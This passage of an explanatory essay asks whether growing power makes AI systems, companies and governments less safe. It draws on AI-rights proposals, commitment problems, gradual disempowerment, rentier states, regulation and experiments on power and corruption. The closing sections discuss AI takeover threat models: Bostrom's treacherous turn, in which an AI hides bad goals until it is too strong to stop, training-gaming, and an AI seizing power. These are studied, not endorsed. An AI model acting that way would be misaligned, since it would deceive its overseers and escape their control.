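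The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other. If one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case, and the losing side might not survive to bring it.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead to give AIs some of the rights that companies have, such as the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might then develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and the two sides can then make another. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals both have gained more than the 5,000 a successful attack would have brought.

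This result depends on trade being likely to continue for a long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of deals needed. But if each deal has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total from trade is only 3,000, however long both sides are willing to continue. Trade beats an attack only if that chance is below 0.06%. The model also ends when one side wins, but a real victor would keep using what it had captured. If that brought in 4 for every 3 that trade would have brought, the total from trade would never exceed the total from attacking. Peace would then require people to contribute more to the AI's goals than it could get by using their resources itself, which is close to Mohseni's condition for exchange.

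Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could let people keep contributing for a long time. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because typing would take time away from surgery. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything may still pay them to maintain its servers. It gains more from delegating as its own time becomes more valuable.

But comparative advantage does not guarantee anyone a living. The secretary needs somewhere to live, and if the surgeon could use his flat as a second operating theatre, she might outbid him for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails if AIs are short of something people need to survive, such as energy. They reply that a more powerful AI might remove the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, and then be short of something people do not need.

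They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded with each other for a long time have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence supports the claim that commerce can change how people treat those they might otherwise fight, but we can infer little from it about a party that could win a fight with almost no losses.

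Salib and Goldstein do not claim that their proposal would work on such a party. They expect rights to matter only for AIs of moderate power, a category they define broadly enough to include some superintelligent systems. People can control weaker AIs without granting them rights. The most powerful AIs could defeat humanity with little loss to themselves and would have no use for human labour, so granting or withholding rights would make no difference to them: "We are dead either way." That threshold is very high, because an AI would have to win before people could hit back or destroy the things it wanted.

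An AI of moderate power could use its rights to become too powerful, for instance by buying weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not let AIs improve or copy themselves freely, or keep their activities private. They would also attach duties to the rights, such as keeping records of how an AI uses its computing power. So although their proposal is meant to make peace possible without shared values, it also includes measures to limit AIs' power.

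### A promise that cannot last

Fighting is wasteful, so there is usually some deal that both sides would prefer. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what remains. Each side can therefore expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, and both do better under any division that gives each more than 40%. Two political science papers, James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explain why such deals can still fail when one side is growing stronger.

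Suppose two clans share a valley that yields 100 sacks of grain a year, and they look only two years ahead. If they fight this year, the older clan has a 90% chance of winning. Next year the younger clan's sons will have grown up, and the older clan's chance will be only 10%. A fight ruins a fifth of the harvest that year and every year after, and the winner takes the rest.

If the clans fight now, the older clan can expect 90% of 160 sacks, or 144, and the younger clan can expect 16. Both would do better under a promise to divide every harvest 75 to 25, which would give them 150 and 50 sacks over the two years. But next year the younger clan could expect 72 sacks from a fight, so it will not settle for 25, and the older clan will get at most 28. Even if the younger clan hands over this year's entire harvest, the older clan gets no more than 128 in total. It therefore attacks now, and the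 clans lose 40 sacks they could have shared.

Neither clan is lying or bloodthirsty. The younger clan may sincerely want to keep its promise, but the older clan has no way to hold it to that promise next year. People who expect AI to overtake them are in the older clan's position. They cannot enforce a promise either, which is why humans in Mohseni's model sometimes stop AI development that could have benefited both sides. Incentives cannot make the younger clan's promise credible here, but shared values can, if the clan cares enough about its neighbours to go on giving them 75 sacks.

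Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer. The example supports them if the gains are large enough. If cooperation adds 10 sacks a year, the older clan could get up to 110 this year and 38 next year, and this total of 148 makes peace possible. But if the younger clan bargains as hard as it can next year, the older clan will get only the 8 sacks it could expect from fighting then. Cooperation would then have to add more than 36 sacks a year to prevent the attack.

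The stronger side may have a similar reason to distrust the weaker one. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a superintelligence might find it easier to take people apart for materials than to watch them constantly in case they built a rival AI. Leaving them alive would be safer if they could credibly promise never to build one, but they have no obvious way to do that.

### Who enforces the law on the strongest?

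Police deter thieves and courts deter dishonest police, but somebody must also restrain the judges. Hobbes ends this series with a sovereign whom nobody may judge. John Locke replied in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that this is like protecting yourself from polecats and foxes by letting a lion eat you. His objection applies to the town with the street markets, where the ruler can settle every dispute between traders, but the traders have nobody to turn to when the dispute is with her.

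The alternative is for the members of a society to restrain each other. If 100 people are equally strong, a thief among them faces 99 opponents. If one agent has 60% of all the strength, the others cannot stop it even if they all unite. An agent with 30% can still get its way if enough of the others don't join in. This kind of law therefore works only if no agent is stronger than the group that would actually oppose it.

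Salib and Goldstein think written law helps people act together, because judges, police officers and soldiers mostly follow it and expect others to do the same. It could also reassure humans and AIs about each other. Even when AIs have contract rights, the best response to an attack is to attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side and the other payoffs stay as they were. Each side then does better by attacking if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%. More profitable trade therefore makes suspicion between the two sides less dangerous, and laws that both visibly keep can reduce that suspicion.

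Written law still needs people willing to apply it. If every police officer takes bribes whenever it is safe, the town needs somebody to watch the police, and then somebody to watch the watchers. In practice, towns rely on a fair number of officials who would refuse a bribe even if nobody would ever find out.

Barnett expects AIs to enforce the law on one another because they would all benefit from it. But they might benefit less than people do. According to the abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, people need general rules because they can process only limited information, tend to be biased and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law.

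AIs might also keep the law among themselves and stop applying it to humans. Hanson's comparison with retirement depends on robots using the same law with us as with each other. An AI that lets others seize human pensions has reason to fear for its own savings if both are in the same banks under the same rules. But if AIs can easily tell the two apart, they can take the pensions without that fear. European settlers in America went on enforcing contracts with each other while they took the land of the Native Americans Hume mentions.

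Harm to everybody's trade may not be enough to stop the robbery of one group. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated everything they owned. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with anyone in Portugal, because they could not recover money from a debtor in the Inquisition's prisons. Barnett's argument predicts this kind of damage. But the Inquisition kept what it confiscated while others bore most of the losses, and according to Emmer even the king and the nobility could do little to stop it.

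## What do companies and governments show?

The Inquisition consisted of ordinary men, and none of them acting alone could have done much to a rich merchant. People have lived for centuries alongside organisations that can do what no individual can, and whose goals differ from most people's. How people have fared is some of the best evidence about agents that are powerful and imperfectly aligned.

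### If AI would be deadly, why aren't companies?

Grace takes the usual argument that advanced AI will end in catastrophe and puts "corporation" in place of "AI". It then runs roughly as follows:

1. Corporations pursue goals, because doing so pays.
2. Their goals do not match human goals, and even a small mismatch is disastrous when an agent pursues its goals to the end. A company that wants only revenue may serve people well for a time, and later use the influence it has gained to harm them.
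3. A corporation is far more capable than any one person, so corporations will gain power and resources until they control the future.

Much of this argument is about as plausible for companies as for AI. No individual could build an airliner, and large companies do seek influence. But companies have not wiped out humanity, and Grace notes that we do not generally expect them to. Something missing from the argument must be protecting us. Grace challenges people who fear AI to identify it and add it to the argument, so that the argument applies to AI and not to companies.

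Companies may be fairly harmless because they are small. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP and no country earns more than a quarter. In the example of the town that needed food and water, an agent that cared only about food did no harm until it controlled more than half of all resources. If companies are fairly harmless for the same reason, we can infer little from their record about an AI that controlled 90% of resources.

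Companies are also made of people. In *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non AI agents*, a participant who appears to be Christiano argues that institutions tend to be weak when their interests conflict with those their members or constituents share, and that they therefore pose a much lower risk than AI. A company that planned to poison a city's water would need chemists, drivers and accountants, most of whom would want safe water themselves and some of whom would report the plan to the police. This protection is weaker when the harm is slow, easy to deny or falls on outsiders. Tobacco companies, for example, had no shortage of staff during the decades when they denied that smoking causes cancer.

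A company also cannot combine many minds into a much greater one. Another participant in the same discussion points out that organisations are superhuman only collectively, since they think no faster and no better than people do. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who voted on each of their moves. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, add that a company employs only a small part of humanity, and that its staff only partly share its goals and are hard to coordinate. They see no clear way for a company to become more powerful than everybody else put together. But they expect people to keep building more capable AI systems until these could overpower humanity.

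These replies name the missing protection, as Grace asks. They also accept that a company's goals would be dangerous if it had enough power. One critic of Grace wrote that humans can't be combined into superintelligent corporations, but that if they could, we should certainly want to give those corporations the right values. So the two sides disagree more about how much power AI systems will have than about whether values matter. Neither side has said how much power it would take for the protection to fail.

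### Governments, and a company with an army

The governments of the United States and China, however, are much more powerful than any company. If people on another planet had never formed a group larger than a family and asked whether large organisations were dangerous, it would be misleading to tell them only about supermarkets and car makers. One reason companies seem fairly safe is that governments would not let them keep nuclear weapons.

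Governments have a worse record. Around 1960, Mao Zedong's government took grain from China's villages based on exaggerated harvest figures, and tens of millions of people starved. The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. Rulers don't go hungry in a famine, but elections and a free press give them a reason to prevent one. Sen has also pointed out that enormous numbers of people in democratic India kept dying of ordinary hunger, so voters seem to protect themselves better against sudden disasters than against slow ones.

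A nuclear war could have killed far more people than any famine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The Soviet government had thousands of warheads, but it still depended on people who did not want everybody to die.

The East India Company's history suggests what a company may do with a government's power. This British trading company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of some 200,000 men. A famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, the company's governor there, reported in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, a figure that some historians consider too high. He also reported that the company had kept up its revenue by force, collecting more in 1771 than in 1768.

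The East India Company taxed starving Bengalis, but in London it sold tea and petitioned Parliament, which began to regulate it in 1773. Power may not explain all of this difference, because the directors probably also cared less about Bengalis than about Londoners. But however little they cared, they could not have taxed starving Bengalis without soldiers.

No government has ruled everyone or lasted forever. The worst governments had rivals abroad, to which people could sometimes flee. So we have no historical example of how a government would act without rivals.

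### When institutions stop needing people

Most governments do not starve their citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this is partly because governments need them. The paper judges institutions by results, calling them aligned when they broadly produce what people want. People keep institutions aligned deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also just by being necessary. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and they can refuse.

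If AI could do people's work better or more cheaply, institutions would depend less on people and might serve them less well. This could happen without any AI seizing power, even if each one did exactly what its operator asked.

In the town with the street markets, again with invented numbers, local traders pay $8 million of the council's yearly income of $10 million. A developer offers $500,000 a year for the land under the markets. Closing them would drive away a tenth of the traders and lose the council $800,000 in taxes, so it keeps them open. Then an automated data centre opens and pays large taxes, while the traders lose business to AI and now pay only $2 million. Closing the markets would now cost the council $200,000 and bring in $500,000. A council that cares only about its budget will close them, although neither its values nor its legal powers have changed.

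The traders can still vote the council out, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes would not be enough, partly because people use one institution to restrain another. For example, people use the state to regulate companies, and the money they earn from companies to influence the state. If they lose influence over one, it becomes harder for them to control the other.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people's control over their governments is already weak, in his view. He thinks Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that citizens who lived on state payments would have a strong reason to campaign full-time for larger ones, and that governments would find this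 disruptive and have a reason to weaken those citizens' influence. States that still let people take part in decisions might also fall behind states that did not.

However, people can be needed and still be treated badly. The miners are paid just enough to turn up, and plantation owners needed their slaves. It also matters whether people can withhold their work, which depends partly on laws, unions and the chance to leave.

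### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money without needing many taxpayers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares them to future states that live on taxes from AI. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of these "rentier states" and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have given many citizens jobs and subsidies but little say in politics. A state that does not need its citizens' money may still treat them generously, but they have little protection if it stops.

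In a 1970 essay on Iran, Hossein Mahdavy observed that a government with large payments from abroad can grow without taxing its citizens (Smith and Waldner, *Rethinking the Resource Curse*). This makes it more independent of them and better able to bribe some groups and repress others. Later writers reversed the slogan "no taxation without representation" to "no representation without taxation".

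This argument assumes that people demand more of a say when the state taxes them, and that a state short of money grants it. Weigel tested the first assumption in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, a study of a large Congolese city where most citizens had never faced a formal tax demand. A property tax campaign covered neighbourhoods chosen at random from 356. Where the campaign ran, the share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. The share of citizens who attended the government's town hall meetings or sent in evaluations of its performance rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31%.

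Because the campaign was assigned at random, it very probably caused the increase. ICTD, a research centre on taxation, cautions that the experiment captured the effect of a first tax demand and cannot show the effect of later ones. The finding also concerns what citizens asked for, not whether the government gave them more power in return.

Most evidence about governments comes from comparing countries. Many studies have found that autocracies with more oil are less likely to become democracies. But comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark cannot isolate the effect of oil, because the two differed in many ways before anyone found oil in Saudi Arabia. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800. Once they allowed for lasting differences between countries, they found no evidence that oil and other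 resources favoured autocracy.

Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced effect from about 1980. They think this is because foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments captured it in the 1970s. This fits Mahdavy's argument well, because oil can free a government from depending on its taxpayers only if the government gets the money.

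Smith and Waldner doubt there is a general rule even for recent decades. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Results in Africa and Southeast Asia are mixed. Smith and Waldner think the effect is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it may be misleading. Some of these small states might not have survived without oil, and similar principalities that had no oil and lost their independence are missing from the data. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, the evidence for a general effect disappears.

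Norway is the usual example of a country that has stayed democratic despite its oil. The Intelligence Curse, which applies the rentier argument to AI, lists it among rentier states. Norway was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, so voters could decide what to do with the money. But Norwegians also still pay high taxes, and the state could not run its hospitals or army without its people. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can survive a large income from oil, but weaker evidence about a state that could do without its people, since no such state has ever existed.

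### All humans, or most of them?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection. Like Barnett, its author expects humans to keep their capital when wages disappear. But only a few people own much capital, so the author expects power to pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. The author asks why these few would let themselves lose control too, if their AI systems told them the truth and did what they wanted. The author guesses that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among a few.

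A defender of Kulveit and colleagues' view imagined two teams of humans and AIs competing for power. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other tells its AI to do the same, provided that the humans stay in charge. If only the stronger team survives, the defender expects it to be the one whose humans have lost control. A critic asked why both teams could not survive. Weak countries survive beside much stronger ones today, though partly because conquest is expensive. The disagreement depends on how fierce the competition would be, which neither side has measured.

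The difference is not very reassuring for most people. If an AI closes the town's markets, it hardly matters to the traders whether it does so for its own ends or for a rich family with which it is perfectly aligned.

Jedlička (2026) thinks in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate resistance. Their scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people react to what they expect. Savers who believe a bank will fail may withdraw their money and make it fail, and workers who expect to lose their influence may organise before they do.

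This objection is stronger in the near term than in the long term. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a tax revolt hurts a government that needs the taxes. Once employers don't need the workers and governments don't need their taxes, people have to rely on the laws and votes they already have. The paper on token taxes therefore proposes that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. But a later government could repeal the tax, just as the younger clan in the valley could break its promise once it was stronger.

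### Duties that grow with power

Governments usually make stricter rules for powerful companies without first finding out whether their intentions are good. In EU competition law, for example, a firm is dominant if it can act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers, which is close to what relative power means here. In its *Michelin* judgment of 1983, the European Court of Justice held that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition.

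Michelin's Dutch subsidiary had roughly 60% of the market for new replacement tyres for lorries and buses in the Netherlands, while its main rivals had between 4 and 8% each. It gave dealers discounts for meeting yearly sales targets. The Court found that these discounts tied dealers to Michelin and were an abuse of its position, although it rejected some of the European Commission's other findings and reduced the fine.

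An example with invented numbers shows why such a discount can be harmless from a small firm but harmful from a large one. A dealer gets 5% off his whole year's purchases from a tyre maker if they reach $100,000. By December he has bought $90,000 worth. The last $10,000 of purchases will earn him a $5,000 discount, so a rival would have to sell him those tyres at half price to compete. If the maker is small, the dealer can avoid this problem by switching entirely to another maker in January. If it is dominant, he can't, because too many of his customers insist on its tyres.

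A small tyre maker could lawfully offer the same discount for the same reason, to sell more tyres. The Court did not have to find that Michelin was greedier than its rivals. It also said that a firm should not be reproached merely for being dominant, however it became so. The law condemns conduct, but which conduct it condemns depends partly on the firm's position.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Each year, they must assess the risks they create for society, including risks to elections, public health and children. They must also reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. A platform that stays below the threshold for a year loses these extra duties, whether or not its owners have become more responsible. Amazon argued that an online shop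 does not pose risks of this kind, but the EU's General Court dismissed its challenge in November 2025.

Banking rules come closest to stating how much safer a more powerful agent has to be. The international standards of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision require the most important banks to fund themselves with extra capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer. The extra capital ranges from 1% to 3.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. The amount depends on a score based on the bank's size, its links with other banks, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and how much business it does across borders. According to the Committee, the score measures how much damage the bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is.

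When the US Federal Reserve set its own capital surcharges for banks in 2015, it aimed to make the expected damage from the failure of a very important bank similar to that from a large but less important one. If one bank's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, it should be a fifth as likely. A careful bank and a reckless one with the same importance score face the same surcharge, though other rules deal with the risks each bank takes.

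Regulators can measure a company's capital and count its users much more easily than they can observe its motives, which is one reason to base duties on position. But position can also be a reason to examine character. In Britain, senior bankers need a regulator's approval before they take up their posts, and the regulator considers their honesty and integrity as well as their competence. Bankers face this check and bakers don't because a dishonest banker can do more harm, not because bankers are assumed to be less honest.

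## Does power change an agent's values or reveal them?

A regulator who checks a banker's honesty before approving her for a senior post assumes that her record in junior posts helps predict how she will use more power. People have doubted this kind of assumption since antiquity.

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd in Lydia who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning it inwards makes him invisible. He seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and predicts that both would rob and kill as they pleased. He suggests that everybody would like to wrong others and get away with it, but that most people are too weak to be sure they can. On this account, they therefore agree on laws against wronging anyone and call obeying these laws justice. Glaucon does not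 believe this, but he wants to hear Socrates refute it.

Socrates answers in Book IV that justice is a condition of the soul in which reason rules and the appetites keep to their own work. A person in this condition would not rob a temple or betray a friend. In Book X he adds that we should act justly whether or not we have the ring. In Glaucon's story, all justice is alignment by incentives, while Socrates thinks some people act well for reasons they would still have with the ring.

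The historian Lord Acton wrote in an 1887 letter that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". He was complaining that a fellow historian, Mandell Creighton, had judged the popes too kindly. Acton wanted historians to presume against people in power, and more strongly the more power they had.

Powerful people might behave badly for at least three reasons. Power may change what they value, which is how most people understand Acton. It may reveal what they valued all along, as Glaucon suggests. Or it may attract people whose values were already bad, so that dishonest clerks are more likely than honest ones to run for mayor.

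Whether government jobs attract dishonest people seems to depend on the country. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had Indian students roll dice in private and paid them according to the numbers they reported. Students who reported suspiciously high numbers were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the reverse in Denmark, in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019). The results may differ because government jobs attract dishonest people mainly where officials can take bribes.

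### Leaders chosen by lot

People who are already corrupt may be drawn to office, so it is hard to learn from real officials whether power corrupts. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) therefore gave power to people at random in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*.

In their first experiment, 478 business students at a Swiss university played for real money, and 162 of them were randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide money with followers, who were in the same room but had no say and did not know who their leader was. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points at a total cost of 60 to the followers. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points at a total cost of 180 to the followers. Leaders' power varied with the number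 of followers they had (one or three) and the number of options (three or four).

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019) ran the same game at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table gives the percentage of leaders who took extra points at their followers' expense. The figures for the Swiss students are estimates from a statistical model.

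| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made selfish choices more common in both experiments, while having more followers did so only among the Swiss students.

Both results could occur without anyone's values changing. Suppose a student dislikes cheating others as much as losing 100 points. She will refuse to do it for 50 points but agree for 150, so adding the 150-point option reveals her values without changing them. The number of followers could matter for a similar reason. Taking 50 points makes a single follower lose 60, but three followers lose 20 each, so a student who refuses to take more than 30 from any one person will do it only when she has three followers. Bendahan and colleagues mention this possibility.

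Their second experiment compared what people did with what they had said. Before anybody knew who would lead, the researchers asked 270 students what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions in three stages. All began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and in the third stage the same 72 also got the very selfish option.

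Among the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those with less power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with only 19% of those with more power. The leaders with less power behaved almost the same way throughout the three stages, so practice alone does not explain the difference. But more than half of them also at least once broke the rule they had endorsed, gaining about a dollar each time.

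Bendahan and colleagues conclude that leaders easily changed their moral perspectives once they had experienced power. But their evidence shows how leaders behaved, and the reported poll of what leaders thought was right came before the game. The data would be the same if the students still thought the selfish choice was wrong when they made it.

Giurge and colleagues came closer to measuring a change in values. After students learned how many followers they would have, but before they divided the money, they read three moral dilemmas unrelated to the game, such as whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose. They then ranked the considerations that mattered most to them. Leaders with three followers put less weight on principles such as justice and the common good, scoring about 6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100, where the average was 39. This is some evidence that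 power can change how people think about right and wrong within minutes. But the same leaders were no more selfish with the money, and the number of followers may have been confounded with the number of people in the room. Mead (2018) found that gaining power made people with high testosterone score higher on entitlement and willingness to exploit others.

### Do good people stay good?

If power only reveals values, it should make good people behave better, or at least no worse. Bendahan and colleagues measured the students' honesty with a personality questionnaire several weeks before the game. The more honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start. But power led honest and dishonest leaders alike to become more selfish, and the researchers found no sign that honesty weakened this effect. Since only 72 leaders received more power, the experiment could have missed a modest protective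 effect. The results are also consistent with honest leaders behaving better than dishonest ones at every level of power.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, reached the more hopeful conclusion that power's effect depends on people's moral identity, meaning how important being moral is to their idea of themselves. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful also made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a situation. This supports the idea that power frees people to do what they already wanted. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes an experiment in which an irritating fan blew on the participants. Those whom the researchers had led to feel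 powerful more often switched it off or pushed it away.

The two studies need not contradict each other, because feeling powerful is different from being able to take other people's money, and someone with a strong moral identity may not score high on an honesty questionnaire.

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. They found no significant overall effect of a temporary sense of power on helping, giving or cooperating.

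The average may hide a difference between public and private behavior, as Glaucon would have expected. Power made participants kinder by about 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see what they did, but less kind by about 0.37 when nobody could, though the margin of error for the second figure just includes zero. These figures rest on 10 and 13 results respectively, since most studies did not say whether anyone was watching. The tables that Zhu and colleagues published also contain mistakes, such as an effect of −0.88 listed with a margin of error from 0.62 to 1.14, which excludes the effect itself. The pattern is suggestive, but confirming it would take a large new experiment.

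Many studies of power ask participants to remember a time when they had power instead of giving them any, and some of the effects found this way have proved fragile. Psychologists once reported that feeling powerful improved people's performance at golf and darts by about 0.7 standard deviations. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* repeated the work with 603 people and found an effect of 0.09. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues found in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that the effects of remembering power shrink or reverse when people struggle to think of an example.

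On the other side, *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?* (Galinsky, Turek and colleagues, 2024) examined 270 statistically significant results from experiments on power. Very small p-values were much more common than p-values just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, which would not be expected if none of the effects were real. At least some of the effects are therefore real, but the analysis covers everything from confidence to risk-taking and leaves out experiments that found no significant effect.

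### What a laboratory leaves out

A student who divides some money in an experiment is in a very different position from a ruler. She has no flatterers, no rivals who might kill her if she stepped down, and no years to get used to having her way. Real leaders also have reputations to protect, which might make them behave better than anonymous students.

The allocation games also differ from real politics in that every leader had complete control over the money, and no follower could refuse a division or complain about it. The experiments varied how much a leader could do and how many people it affected, but not the leader's power relative to the followers. In effect, they compare the absolute rulers of a small town and a large one, but the question about the street markets was what happens when a mayor becomes an absolute ruler.

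Older economic games vary relative power. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can reject the proposal and leave both with nothing. In a dictator game, the other player has to accept. Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues found in a 2004 review that proposers in ultimatum games offer about 40% of the money on average. Christoph Engel found in a 2011 review that dictators give about 28%. Some of the apparent fairness in the ultimatum game is therefore caution about being rejected. But many dictators give something when they could keep it all, so they are not as selfish as Glaucon's shepherd.

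A gradual loss of power may even be worse for the weaker side than a complete one. Giurge and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Michel Handgraaf and others in which players became more selfish as their power over another person grew, but less so when that person was entirely powerless. Perhaps players felt they should take care of a helpless person but still saw a weak one as an opponent. Hume expected our humanity to protect those too weak to resist us, and this result gives him some support, at least in the laboratory.

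### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a worrying possibility he calls the treacherous turn. Suppose developers test an AI by confining it and releasing it only if it behaves well. An AI with bad goals that is clever enough to understand this will behave well in order to be released. Once it is too strong for anybody to stop, it will pursue the goals it hid while it was weak.

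An agent's good record is weaker evidence of good goals when the agent is more capable, because a capable agent with bad goals is more likely to pass the tests anyway. Suppose you think an agent is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and that it would certainly behave well if they were good. If a less capable agent with bad goals would pass a year of tests only 20% of the time, a clean record raises the chance that its goals are good from 50% to 83%. If a more capable one would pass 99% of the time, the same record raises that chance to just over 50%.

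An agent can become harmful as it gains power even if it never pretended to be safe. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being useful. When it becomes stronger, it discovers that it can do this by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Its goal hasn't changed, but it has an option it lacked before. Its earlier behavior was therefore little evidence of how it would act with more power, just as a clerk's record of never stealing is little evidence of honesty if she has never handled money.

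A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that training AI systems runs into the same difficulty. A capable enough AI would earn high marks in training whatever its goals were, if it expected those marks to help it later, so training could not favour good goals over bad ones. This argument assumes that the AI already has long-term goals and an understanding of its situation. It is weaker for an AI that has neither yet, because training could give that AI good goals before it could fake them.

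Small temptations help show whether a person has good goals, because few people with bad goals are careful enough to resist every small gain for the sake of a large one years later. An official who never cheats on his expenses, even when he thinks nobody will check, is probably honest. An AI with bad goals might be patient enough to resist every small temptation, so the same behavior would be weaker evidence that its goals are good.

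Researchers could test how power affects a language model's behavior by having it divide money with a partner who can reject the offer, then with one who cannot. In the same discussion, someone who had seen experiments with language models in simulated games guessed that Claude is more altruistic than the median Westerner and that most other models are about as altruistic or slightly less so, but warned that the models had nothing to gain or lose and nothing to spend the money on. Language models have also read many descriptions of these games, including what people think of players who keep everything, so a generous offer may reflect the model's knowledge of what generosity looks like. It would be a bad sign if the model lowered its offers once the partner could no longer refuse, but we would learn much less if it kept them the same.

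### What would a takeover tell us?

If a weak agent's good conduct is poor evidence of its values, a strong agent's bad conduct ought to be better evidence. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, considers an extreme case in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), asking whether it would be worse for an AI to seize the world or for a human to do so with AI's help.

Davidson expects AIs to have better values than people on average, because evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, while developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can watch them far more closely. But the average is the wrong comparison, because whoever takes over the world would not be an average person, just as real officials are not a random sample of the population.

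An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Human values average 0 on a scale where higher is better, and about two thirds of humans score between −1 and 1. AIs average 1, but our estimates of their values are spread twice as widely because we know less about them. Both follow a bell curve, and anyone who scores below −2 seizes power. Among those who seize power, humans average −2.4 and AIs average −2.9, so the AIs in this group are worse than the humans even though AIs are better overall.

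Davidson draws a graph with this shape but does not fully trust it. He thinks whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects other people's rights and accepts correction. A takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to teach an AI this respect, but only moderate evidence that its other goals were bad. If those goals were entirely independent of this respect, a takeover would be no evidence about them.

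A human who took over would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and might be vengeful or cruel in ways that nobody would train into an AI. But dictators often do terrible things to get or keep power, so one who felt completely secure might behave better. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he worries that future AIs will learn mostly from automated tasks, which reward getting things done more than being kind. An AI trained that way might fill the future with things of little value to anybody.

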